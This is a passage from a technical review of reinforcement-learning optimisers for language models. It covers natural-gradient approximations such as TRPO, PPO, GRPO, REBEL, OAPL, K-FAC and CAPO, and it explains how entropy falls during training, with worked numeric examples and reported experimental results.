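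Trainers can also sample some prompts more than others. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a method that stops sampling a prompt once it has a correct response and keeps sampling the others, up to a fixed number of rounds. If a prompt still has only failures, the method replaces one of them with a correct response from an earlier training step, when one exists. This can restore the training signal on prompts that the model used to solve, but not on those it has never solved. If each response has a 0.001 probability of being correct, four rounds of 16 samples produce no correct response 94% of the time.

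A teacher model is the only one of these substitutes that can score the whole vocabulary in one pass, because it computes a probability for every next token. Let $\pi_T$ be the teacher's probabilities. If the objective at one position is to reduce $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)$, the quantity $\log(\pi_T(v)/\pi(v))$, minus its average under $\pi$, takes the place of the advantage. An exact natural step then gives

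$$\pi'(v)\;\propto\;\pi(v)^{1-\eta}\,\pi_T(v)^{\eta}.$$

Suppose a teacher gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. A step of size 0.5 raises the student's probability of A from 0.05 to 0.33, without the student having to sample A first. This meets the condition that the trainer has a score for every action, but the scores measure agreement with the teacher instead of reward. If the teacher prefers a wrong token, the student learns to prefer it too.

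Written solutions from a teacher carry less information per position because they show only the tokens the teacher chose. Training on them uses the same logit update as before, with $\hat A=1$ and the token $k$ taken from the teacher's text. The student therefore does not have to draw about $1/p$ samples before a rare solution appears. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a clearly higher pass@$k$ than its starting model at every sample count they tested.

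## Training methods that approximate the natural gradient

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Fisher matrix with about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. They would fill roughly 98 million terabytes at two bytes each, and inverting the matrix by standard methods would take on the order of 10²⁹ operations.

A trainer can avoid storing the Fisher matrix $F$, because its product with a vector $v$ can be computed as the average of $\psi(\psi^\top v)$ over sampled actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the usual procedure, conjugate gradient, which solves $Fx=\nabla J$ through repeated such products. Each product takes about as much computation as another gradient calculation, so an update that needs ten of them takes several times as much as an ordinary gradient update. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *REBEL* that even this version of the natural gradient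 does not scale to modern generative models.

The Fisher matrix is also hard to estimate from samples. Each sampled token adds one direction to the estimate, so 512 responses of 1,000 tokens cover at most 512,000 of the 7 billion directions. In the remaining directions, the estimated length of a step is zero, and the step depends on how the trainer regularises the matrix. Practical methods therefore keep only part of the rule: they limit how far the policy moves, use the exponentiated update as a target for sampled responses, or roughly estimate the Fisher matrix.

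### TRPO and PPO

TRPO, which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, keeps the most. It maximises the average of $\rho A$, where $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, subject to a limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence between the two policies. With a linear approximation of the objective and a quadratic one of the divergence, the solution is a natural gradient step of size

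$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\nabla J^\top F^{-1}\nabla J}}.$$

TRPO finds the natural gradient direction by conjugate gradient, then shortens the step if the true divergence exceeds the limit or the objective fails to improve. For a tabular policy with one state, the denominator in the step size formula is the variance of the reward. That variance is 0.087 in the three-action example, so a limit of 0.01 gives a step size of 0.48.

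PPO followed in 2017 and dropped both the Fisher matrix and the hard limit. It takes several ordinary gradient steps on the same batch of samples, using the objective

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon=0.2$, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and an action with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. This costs almost nothing beyond an ordinary gradient step, and PPO became the standard method for training language models on human preferences.

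Clipping is a weak substitute for a KL limit. In the three-action example, the clipped objective reaches its maximum at every policy that gives A a probability of at least 0.06, B at least 0.42 and C at most 0.48. The exact natural step leads to one such policy, with probabilities of 0.104, 0.440 and 0.457. Another has probabilities of 0.58, 0.42 and 0. Since all these policies have the same objective value, the result depends on the path that the gradient steps take.

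Gao and colleagues object that clipping cannot guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one, and that it applies the same range to every response. A KL limit, by contrast, would let a rare response double in probability if common ones changed little. The exact step in the example multiplies the probability of A by 2.07, well outside PPO's range.

### Does GRPO approximate the natural gradient?

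GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but removes the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of responses and gives each one the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Abrahamsen (2025), in *ISOPO*, describes GRPO and similar methods as efficient approximations to the natural policy gradient, because their repeated clipped steps hold the policy near a recent version of itself.

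With one update per batch of fresh samples, this description fails. The current policy is then the one that produced the samples, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping never acts. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, write the gradient for one token as

$$\mathbf 1_{\text{clip}}\cdot \hat A\cdot\rho\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta,$$

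where $\mathbf 1_{\text{clip}}$ is 0 for a clipped token and 1 otherwise. At $\rho=1$ only the advantage and the gradient of the log-probability remain. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show that the expected update for a prompt with right-or-wrong rewards is then $\nabla J/\sigma$, the ordinary gradient divided by the standard deviation of the reward. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise derives GRPO's gradient from the policy gradient theorem. No Fisher matrix appears in either derivation.

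Dividing by $\sigma$ moves GRPO partway towards the natural gradient. Suppose a prompt has one right and one wrong response, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of the right one. If the right response has probability $p$, the ordinary gradient and the Fisher matrix both equal $p(1-p)$, and $\sigma$ equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO therefore divides the gradient by the square root of the Fisher matrix, rather than by the full matrix as the natural gradient does.

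| Success rate | Ordinary gradient | GRPO | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 1 |

GRPO therefore gives hard prompts more weight than the ordinary gradient does, but less than the natural gradient would. It no longer resembles the natural gradient when a prompt has several possible responses, because dividing by one number does not change the relative sizes of their updates. In the three-action example, GRPO still raises the logit of B 2.5 times as fast as that of A, whereas the natural gradient raises the logit of A faster.

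Ge and colleagues explain the division differently. For policies whose scores are linear in the parameters, with one correct answer per prompt, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward is at most proportional to the variance of its reward. A smaller variance therefore permits a longer step. If different prompts also share no features, their convergence bound for GRPO is better than the one for the unnormalised gradient when the average standard deviation is below 0.4. A prompt's standard deviation is below 0.4 when its success rate is below 20% or above 80%. In tests on mathematics problems, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly in the middle of training. With 7 billion parameters, the differences between forms of normalisation were not statistically significant.

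Most trainers use Adam, which changes the update again by dividing each parameter's average gradient by that gradient's typical size. Multiplying all the advantages by a constant therefore has little effect, and GRPO's rescaling mostly changes the relative weight of different prompts. Adam also reduces the problem with units that Kakade raised. In the example where the trainer stored A's logit as $\theta_A=10\varphi$, an Adam step would move the logit about 10 times as far as before, instead of 100 times. But Adam treats each parameter separately, so it ignores the off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix.

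### Several updates per batch

Clipping can take effect from the second update on the same batch. The three-action example illustrates the effect of clipping, using exact expected gradients, the original advantages, a step size of 1 and a clipping range of 0.2.

| Updates on the batch | A | B | C | Clipped actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0.600 | None |
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.401 | 0.545 | None |
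| 2 | 0.058 | 0.454 | 0.488 | B |
| 3 | 0.062 | 0.478 | 0.460 | All |
| Exact natural step | 0.104 | 0.440 | 0.457 | |

After the third update the gradient is zero, so training on this batch stops. C ends at almost the same probability as under the natural step, but nearly all the probability it lost has gone to B. The ratio for B ends at 1.36, above the clipping limit of 1.2, because a step can overshoot the limit and clipping does not bring the ratio back.

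Clipping also does not change where training can settle. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) proves that, for small enough steps, the expected clipped update leaves a policy unchanged only if the expected unclipped update also leaves it unchanged. In its exact simulations, clipping affected 54% to 100% of samples early in training, yet every run converged to the fixed point of the unclipped update.

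Clipping helps keep training stable. Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, with two updates per batch. Training became unstable when they removed the clipping, but barely changed when they removed the factor $\rho$ from the gradient. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports the same pattern for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with older samples. However, Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, stayed stable for 300 steps without clipping, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its smaller updates.

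With one update per batch, where clipping cannot act, GRPO improved at first and then collapsed within 800 steps. A small KL penalty towards the starting model did not prevent the collapse. Zhang and colleagues prevented it by discarding every response whose tokens had a geometric mean probability above about 0.86. Their reasoning uses the same geometry as the Fisher matrix: changing one outcome's probability from $p$ to $p+\Delta$ costs a KL divergence of at least about

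$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

The same small change in $p$ produces 25 times as much KL divergence at $p=0.99$ as at $p=0.5$. Training collapsed within 100 steps when responses were discarded at random at the same rate, so it mattered which responses were discarded. On mathematics benchmarks, the method scored 26.0 against GRPO's 25.5 with 3 billion parameters, and 34.0 against 33.0 with 1.5 billion. It also cut training time from 3.37 to 2.85 hours per pass through the data. These experiments support limiting the change in the policy, but they give no evidence that GRPO follows the natural gradient's direction.

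### Fitting the exponentiated update

A second family of methods treats the exponentiated update as a target. Let $\beta=1/\eta$ be the weight on the KL penalty. With the whole response as the action, taking logarithms of the update gives

$$\log\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)}=\frac{r(y)-V_\beta}{\beta},\qquad V_\beta=\beta\log\sum_y\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The left side depends only on the probabilities of a response under two versions of the model, which take little compute to calculate. The trainer can sample responses, calculate the right side for each, and adjust the weights to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. If the two sides matched exactly for every response, this would complete one step of policy mirror descent without a Fisher matrix.

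The difficulty is $V_\beta$, the scaled logarithm of the normaliser, because it depends on every possible response. It lies between the average reward, which it approaches for large $\beta$, and the highest reward, which it approaches for small $\beta$. Consider a prompt with right-or-wrong rewards, a success rate of 0.1 and a KL weight of 0.1. Then

$$V_\beta = 0.1\times\log(0.9+0.1\,e^{10}) = 0.77,$$

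while the average reward is 0.1. A trainer would normally estimate both from a small group. The table gives the possible results for eight samples.

| Successes in eight samples | Chance | Estimate of $V_\beta$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.79 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 3 or more | 4% | At least 0.90 | At least 0.375 |
| True value | | 0.77 | 0.10 |

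The estimate is nearly right if the group contains one success but far off if it contains none, and dividing by the KL weight multiplies the error by ten. The target for the log-probability of a failed response should change by −7.7, but the estimated change is −7.9 with one success in the group and 0 with none. If the trainer uses the average reward instead, the estimated changes are −1.25 and 0, so a single lucky sample affects the target much less.

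### Why Kimi's approximation makes updates more cautious

Moonshot AI trained its language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 using the average reward in place of $V_\beta$. Zhenghao Xu and colleagues analyse this choice in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*. The two quantities agree when $\beta$ is large, but trainers use small values, which make the targets impossible to meet. In the example, the target for a correct response is $(1-0.1)/0.1=9$, which would multiply its probability by $e^9$, or about 8,100. Correct responses have a total probability of 0.1, so no policy can multiply all their probabilities by more than 10.

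The best fit is therefore a compromise. Xu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples and a policy that can represent any distribution, it is the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb E_{\pi'}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)-\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\chi^2(\pi'\,\|\,\pi),\qquad \chi^2(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\left(\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)}-1\right)^2.$$

The constant $\lambda$ makes the new probabilities add to one. The chi-squared term grows with the square of the probability ratio, so it penalises large increases in probability more heavily than the KL divergence does. It also remains when the KL weight is small. For right-or-wrong rewards, its coefficient approaches $p(1-p)/2$ as $\beta$ approaches zero.

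In the example, the exact update would raise the success rate from 0.1 to 0.9996 in one step, while the version with the average reward raises it to 0.746. At the policy with the 0.746 success rate, the chi-squared penalty is 0.217 and the KL penalty is 0.118, so most of the restraint on the update comes from the chi-squared penalty, which the objective does not explicitly include.

The difference is largest for failed responses on hard prompts. In this example, the exact update multiplies their probability by about $e^{-1/\beta}/p$, or 0.00045, while the approximation multiplies it by 0.28. When $\beta$ is small, the approximation's factor is roughly $e^{-p/\beta}$, so it lowers the probability of failed responses more as the success rate rises. Xu and colleagues also find that fitting with the estimated normaliser becomes reliable only when the number of samples exceeds about $1/p$. With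 small groups of samples, the exact target produces much larger errors in practice, although in theory it offers faster progress.

They tested both versions on mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt and a reward of +1 or −1. They split each batch of 512 prompts into 16 successive updates. The table gives average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with 32 answers per problem. For the average-reward method, it gives the result for the best KL weight they tried.

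| Method | Updates per batch | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16 | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| Ordinary gradient on fresh samples | 1 | 18.5 | |
| GSPO, which clips whole responses | 16 | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Average reward as the normaliser | 16 | 19.6 | 44.0 |

Training with the estimated normaliser was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger KL weight. The method closer to the exact exponentiated update therefore did worse than the one that deliberately departed from it.

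The gains over GRPO do not show that fitting the update is better in general, because GRPO seems to have lost accuracy by making 16 updates on ageing samples. On the smaller model, an ordinary gradient with fresh samples came within about one point of the average-reward method and did better than it at one of the three KL weights. The average-reward method tolerated old samples, so the trainer could generate responses in larger batches, and the whole process was 4.6 times as fast per token as with the ordinary gradient. On the larger model, the average-reward method tied with GSPO, as their scores differed by 0.05 points, about one answer in 1,920. The ordinary gradient's result also shows that one update per batch does not always lead to the collapse that Zhang and colleagues observed.

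### Removing the normaliser with pairs

REBEL avoids estimating the normaliser. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, subtracting one target from the other cancels $V_\beta$:

$$\log\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)}-\log\frac{\pi'(y')}{\pi(y')}=\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\beta}.$$

Gao and colleagues fit this difference by least squares. If the fit were exact for every pair, the new policy would be the exponentiated update. They also show that one Gauss–Newton step gives the natural gradient. The step replaces the log-ratios with linear approximations and solves the resulting problem, which is Kakade's linear fit applied to differences between responses.

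In practice REBEL uses AdamW, a version of Adam, and its first step on each batch is an ordinary policy gradient. Both log-ratios start at zero, so the gradient of the squared error is proportional to

$$\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y)-\nabla\log\pi(y')\big),$$

in which each response's reward is the baseline for the other. The same is true when a trainer fits single responses, with the average reward or $V_\beta$ as the baseline. Regression moves the policy towards the exponentiated update only over repeated steps on the same samples, as the fit improves.

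Pairs also carry little information on hard prompts, since both responses fail 81% of the time at a success rate of 0.1.

The theoretical guarantee has the same weakness. After $T$ rounds, the best policy falls short of the comparison policy by at most order $\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the fit and $C$ is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability of being sampled. If correct responses have a total probability of 0.001 of being sampled and the comparison policy produces only correct responses, $C$ is at least 1,000. The second term is then about 0.1 even if the average squared error is only 0.00001.

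Gao and colleagues trained models to summarise forum posts and used GPT-4 to compare each summary with one written by a person. REBEL's win rate was 55.1% with 1.4 billion parameters and 70.2% with 2.8 billion, compared with 51.7% and 67.4% for PPO. With 6.9 billion parameters, the rates were 78.1% and 77.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between REBEL's own runs. REBEL also needs less memory than PPO because it does not train a critic. On an 8-billion-parameter chat model, one round of REBEL scored higher on most benchmarks than direct preference optimization, which learns from preferred and rejected responses, but later rounds generally brought no further improvement. These results show that REBEL is practical at that size, but they do not isolate the contribution of the natural gradient.

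### Estimating the normaliser after all

Two later methods again estimate $V_\beta$. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) introduces A\*-PO, which samples many responses from the starting model before training and uses them to estimate $V_\beta$ once for each prompt. One estimate is enough because the KL penalty is always measured against the starting model, so the normaliser does not change. Training then needs only one new response per prompt.

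*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to a changing policy. Its method, OAPL, estimates $V_\beta$ from each group of responses and trains the model for many steps on samples from an older copy of itself. On three mathematics competitions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with OAPL scored higher than one trained with GRPO, averaged over three runs. OAPL refreshed the copy every 50 steps, while GRPO's samples were at most one step old. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with OAPL matched DeepCoder, an existing programming model trained with a form of GRPO, after about 200,000 sampled responses, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000.

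The working version of OAPL is closer to Kimi's method than its derivation suggests. Ritter and colleagues use separate values of $\beta$ for estimating $V_\beta$ and for fitting the policy. In the mathematics experiments, they tried 1 and 5 for the estimate, and 0.01 and 0.001 for the fit. For a success rate of 0.1, a $\beta$ of 1 gives an estimate of 0.16, and a $\beta$ of 5 gives 0.11, close to the average reward of 0.1. Using 0.01 for both the estimate and the fit would give an estimate of 0.98. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) points out this departure from the theory in both A\*-PO and OAPL. The success of these methods is therefore weak evidence on whether a trainer should estimate the true normaliser.

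### Using the Fisher matrix through the samples

The remaining methods estimate the Fisher matrix itself. One way to shrink the problem is to work with responses instead of parameters. Let $J$ be a matrix whose $m$ rows are the log-probability gradients of $m$ sampled responses, and let $\hat A$ be the list of their advantages. The sampled policy gradient is $J^\top\hat A/m$ and the sampled Fisher matrix is $J^\top J/m$. If the rows of $J$ are independent, multiplying the gradient by the pseudoinverse gives

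$$J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}\hat A.$$

The matrix to invert now has only $m^2$ entries, or 262,144 for 512 responses. Storing the gradients would take more memory, about seven terabytes for 512 gradients of 7 billion numbers each.

Abrahamsen applies this formula separately to each layer of the network, which keeps the stored gradients small. Without regularisation, the step changes each sampled response's log-probability by its advantage, to first order, including any noise in that advantage, so the method adds a constant to the diagonal of $JJ^\top$.

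A simpler version of ISOPO ignores how the responses interact. It divides each response's gradient by an estimate of its length under the Fisher matrix, again layer by layer, and then multiplies by the advantage. In the three-action example, with exact averages and no regularisation, this raises the logit of B 1.7 times as fast as that of A. The ratio is 2.5 for the ordinary gradient and 0.35 for the natural gradient, so the rescaling closes less than half of the gap between them.

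Both versions need only one backward pass, and Abrahamsen describes the extra computation as negligible. The evidence is limited to a 0.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with two or three runs per method. Validation scores rose faster than with GRPO or REINFORCE, although one comparison plots the best run at each point. A more informative test compared dividing by the Fisher length with dividing by the ordinary length. Both raised the score, but only the Fisher version reduced the policy's drift from its starting point. The theory predicts this, but the experiment is too small to show that it holds for larger models.

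### Layer-by-layer approximations

K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, exploits the structure of a network's linear layers. The gradient of such a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input $a$ and a signal $g$ that comes back from the output. *Hamilton-Zero* (2026), which uses K-FAC to train a model of quantum systems, writes the Fisher matrix of a layer in terms of these two quantities. K-FAC approximates it as

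$$\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\big]\approx\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[gg^\top\big],$$

where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The approximation ignores correlations between inputs and signals, and usually between layers as well. In return, the trainer can invert the two small matrices separately.

A layer with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights. Its full Fisher matrix would have about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ entries, while the two Kronecker factors that approximate it have 137 million between them. That is about three numbers per weight, compared with the two that Adam stores. The final layer needs much larger factors, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives one of them ten billion entries.

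Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, consider K-FAC infeasible for language models because it needs too much memory. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) avoids full K-FAC for a similar reason, and warns that a common shortcut for estimating the Fisher matrix can be inaccurate. The trainer must also add a constant to the matrix's diagonal before inverting it, as Kakade did. *Hamilton-Zero* describes this step as trading accuracy for stability.

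Some evidence suggests that related approximations can work on larger language models. *DyKAF* (2025) updates a Kronecker approximation of the Fisher matrix during training. It achieved a higher average score than AdamW and two other optimisers when fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters. But the experiment trained only small matrices added to the attention layers. The model also learned from examples rather than rewards, so the experiment did not test the optimiser with the noisy advantage estimates and changing samples of reinforcement learning.

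*Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation, which grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. On simulated control tasks, policies trained this way learned faster than those trained with the ordinary gradient, Adam or conjugate-gradient methods. Those policies are far smaller than language models, so the method may not have the same speed advantage in training language models.

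### Using curvature to reject tokens

Melo and colleagues use the Fisher matrix $F$ to filter the data rather than to change the direction of the gradient. Their method, CAPO, considers only the final layer of the model. For each token, it predicts the step $\Delta$ that Adam would take in that layer, then estimates the resulting KL divergence, as $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, and the change in expected reward. It excludes tokens that exceed a limit on either quantity from the update.

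The calculation needs only products with the step, so it never forms the Fisher matrix. Sampling each token from a short list of likely candidates further reduces the computation, because most of the final layer's gradient is then zero. CAPO rejected at most about 8% of tokens early in training and fewer than 2% later, and it added little computation.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, five times the usual learning rate and one-twelfth of the usual batch size. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE all learned quickly under these settings and then collapsed, while CAPO remained stable. CAPO needed one-thirtieth as many responses as GRPO under its usual settings to reach the same accuracy on problems like those in training, and one-ninth as many across eight other benchmarks. Much of that saving comes from the higher learning rate and smaller batches, which CAPO made usable.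 Adding the filter to Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE also prevented their collapse.

CAPO has the strongest result here for an explicit Fisher estimate on a language model of this size, although Melo and colleagues describe their experiments as academic in scale. CAPO still computes a GRPO gradient from the accepted tokens, and Adam rescales it. The gain therefore comes from keeping each change in the policy small, as clipping does, and not from turning the update towards the natural gradient.

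## Predicting how entropy changes during training

Language models' outputs tend to become less varied during reinforcement learning. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. Without steps to prevent it, the average entropy of the models' next-token probabilities fell to nearly zero. About 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Researchers use the natural policy gradient mainly to explain this fall.

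### The link between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that accuracy $R$ on test problems followed the entropy $H$ closely:

$$R = -a\,e^{H}+b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. Two constants were enough to fit more than 200 measurements from a run. With constants fitted to the first 36 steps, the formula predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. For a 7-billion-parameter model, three training methods gave the same curve. The formula also implies that accuracy can't exceed $b-a$, its predicted value when the entropy reaches zero.

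The law describes runs that use no method to maintain entropy, and Cui and colleagues note different patterns with other models and older samples. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an entropy bonus that grew whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy stayed at about 0.31, compared with 0.018 under plain GRPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4% with the bonus and 45.0% without it. A model can therefore improve while keeping most of its entropy, so the fitted curve describes one common path of training rather than a fixed relationship between entropy and accuracy.

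### Deriving the covariance formula

Let $\Delta z_a$ be the change in the logit of action $a$ in one state, and $\overline{\Delta z}$ the average change under the policy. For a short step, the softmax function changes each probability by

$$\Delta\pi(a) = \pi(a)\,(\Delta z_a-\overline{\Delta z}).$$

The entropy changes by $-\sum_a\Delta\pi(a)\,(\log\pi(a)+1)$. The 1 drops out because the changes in probability sum to zero, which leaves

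$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_a\pi(a)\,\log\pi(a)\,(\Delta z_a-\overline{\Delta z}) = -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big).$$

Cui and colleagues adapted this result from a 2025 blog post by Jiacai Liu. The covariance is positive and entropy falls when the logits of likely actions rise more than those of unlikely ones.

So far, the derivation has not used an update rule. It takes the logit changes as given, so it also applies to a language model with shared weights. The second step replaces the logit changes with a prediction. For a tabular policy with exact advantages, the natural update changes each logit by $\eta A(a)$ and the ordinary update by $\eta\pi(a)A(a)$:

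$$\Delta H_{\text{natural}}\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi,\,A\big),\qquad \Delta H_{\text{ordinary}}\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi,\,\pi A\big).$$

For tasks with many states, Cui and colleagues average the formula over the states that the old policy visits. Their average leaves out any change in average entropy that comes from the new policy visiting different states.

### When entropy rises and when it falls

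In the three-action example, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is

$$0.05(-3.00)(0.775)+0.35(-1.05)(0.275)+0.60(-0.51)(-0.225) = -0.148.$$

A natural step of size 1 should therefore raise the entropy by 0.148, and the true rise is 0.130. With a step size of 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.0148 and the true rise is 0.0147. Entropy rises because the best action was rare and the worst was common, so improving the policy first makes its probabilities more even. Once good actions are likely, further steps lower the entropy.

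| Natural step | Entropy before the step | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.824 | +0.148 | +0.130 |
| 2nd | 0.954 | +0.107 | +0.075 |
| 3rd | 1.029 | +0.039 | −0.001 |
| 4th | 1.027 | −0.041 | −0.077 |
| 5th | 0.951 | −0.109 | −0.131 |

The formula predicts the wrong sign on the third step, because a step of size 1 is large for a first-order approximation. After the fifth step, entropy is back to 0.82, but A and C have swapped places and the average reward has risen from 0.225 to 0.778, so no single curve could give reward as a function of entropy for this run. A law like the one Cui and colleagues fitted can hold only once entropy has started to fall, which may be at the start of training for a pretrained model.

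The ordinary update raises entropy less than the natural update. For a step of size 1, the predicted rise is 0.037 and the true rise is 0.031. Even when the ordinary step is lengthened to move the policy as far in KL divergence as the natural step, it raises entropy by only 0.054.

The two formulas can also predict entropy changes in opposite directions. Suppose B and C swap starting probabilities, so that A, B and C have probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. The natural formula then predicts a rise of 0.015, and the ordinary formula predicts a fall of 0.023. The true changes are a rise of 0.005 under the natural update and a fall of 0.028 under the ordinary one. The directions differ because the ordinary update raises the logit of B most, which is already the most common action, while the natural update raises the logit of A most, which is the least common. Evidence for one formula therefore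 does not necessarily support the other.

### The effect of one sampled token

Wang and colleagues calculate the change in entropy from the update that training actually makes after sampling a token $k$. Putting the sampled-token logit update into the covariance formula gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\hat A\Big(S_k-\sum_v\pi(v)\,S_v\Big),\qquad S_v=\pi(v)\,\big(\log\pi(v)+H\big).$$

The formula needs the estimated advantage of only the sampled token and the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, which the model computes anyway. The table applies the formula to the three-action example with true advantages and a step size of 1.

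| Sampled action | Chance | Predicted change in entropy | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | +0.146 | +0.164 |
| B | 0.35 | +0.044 | +0.030 |
| C | 0.60 | +0.024 | +0.021 |
| Weighted average of predictions | | +0.037 | |

The average equals the prediction for the ordinary update and is a quarter of the natural formula's 0.148.

If the update changed only the sampled token's logit, rewarding the token would raise entropy whenever its probability was below $e^{-H}$, which is 0.44 in the example. The full update also changes the other logits, which shifts the threshold. With probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, $e^{-H}$ is 0.42. The second token's probability is above this, but rewarding it still raises entropy because its $S$ of 0.026 is below the average of 0.047.

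*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression and defines a token's entropy polarity as the predicted effect before it is multiplied by the step size. They argue that entropy falls more easily than it rises because the policy samples likely tokens more often, and rewarding those tokens concentrates the probabilities.

However, Wang and colleagues prove that this effect averages to zero when the samples come from the current policy and the advantage does not depend on the token. If every action in the example had an advantage of 1, drawing C would lower entropy by 0.108, while drawing A or B would raise it by 0.188 or 0.159, respectively. C is drawn most often, and the changes cancel when weighted by their probabilities. A short run could still lose entropy if it missed the rarer draws of A and B. For entropy to fall on average,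 to first order, the likely tokens must also have the higher advantages.

### Which tests check the update rule

Putting measured logit changes into the covariance formula tests only whether the calculus is correct. To test whether the natural or ordinary update describes training, a researcher has to predict the logit changes from advantages.

Cui and colleagues did the second kind of test, but with the ordinary formula. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model using GRPO with one update per batch and treated each complete response as an action. For each prompt, they calculated the covariance across its sampled responses, then averaged over prompts. The covariance and the rate at which entropy fell were both large early in training and smaller later, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was larger for easier prompts, as one would expect if a model's likely answers to easy questions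 are usually right.

This is weaker evidence than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says the two quantities "matched exactly", while the results describe their dynamics as similar. Two quantities that both shrink as training slows can look alike for other reasons. Cui and colleagues also divided each response's log-probability by its length. A response of 1,000 tokens with a typical token probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about $10^{-46}$, so the product of probability and advantage in the original formula would be practically zero. The length-normalized version is a reasonable substitute, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

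Jin and colleagues tested both formulas on individual tokens. They recorded the two covariances in five training settings, including GRPO with one update and with four updates per batch, and compared them with the actual changes in entropy. The rank correlations were generally small. They suspect that the AdamW optimiser weakened the correlations, because it rescales each parameter's step, while the theory assumes plain gradient steps. This is plausible, but they did not compare AdamW with plain gradient steps. Shared weights and noisy advantages could also have weakened the correlations.

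Zhang and colleagues also used the sampled-token formula to predict entropy changes from advantages, and report that the predictions closely matched measured changes in local entropy during training. When they then trained only on tokens whose updates were predicted to raise entropy, entropy was preserved but learning was weaker. Training only on tokens predicted to lower it improved reward early on but quickly depleted entropy. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because choosing tokens by their predicted effect changed entropy as expected.

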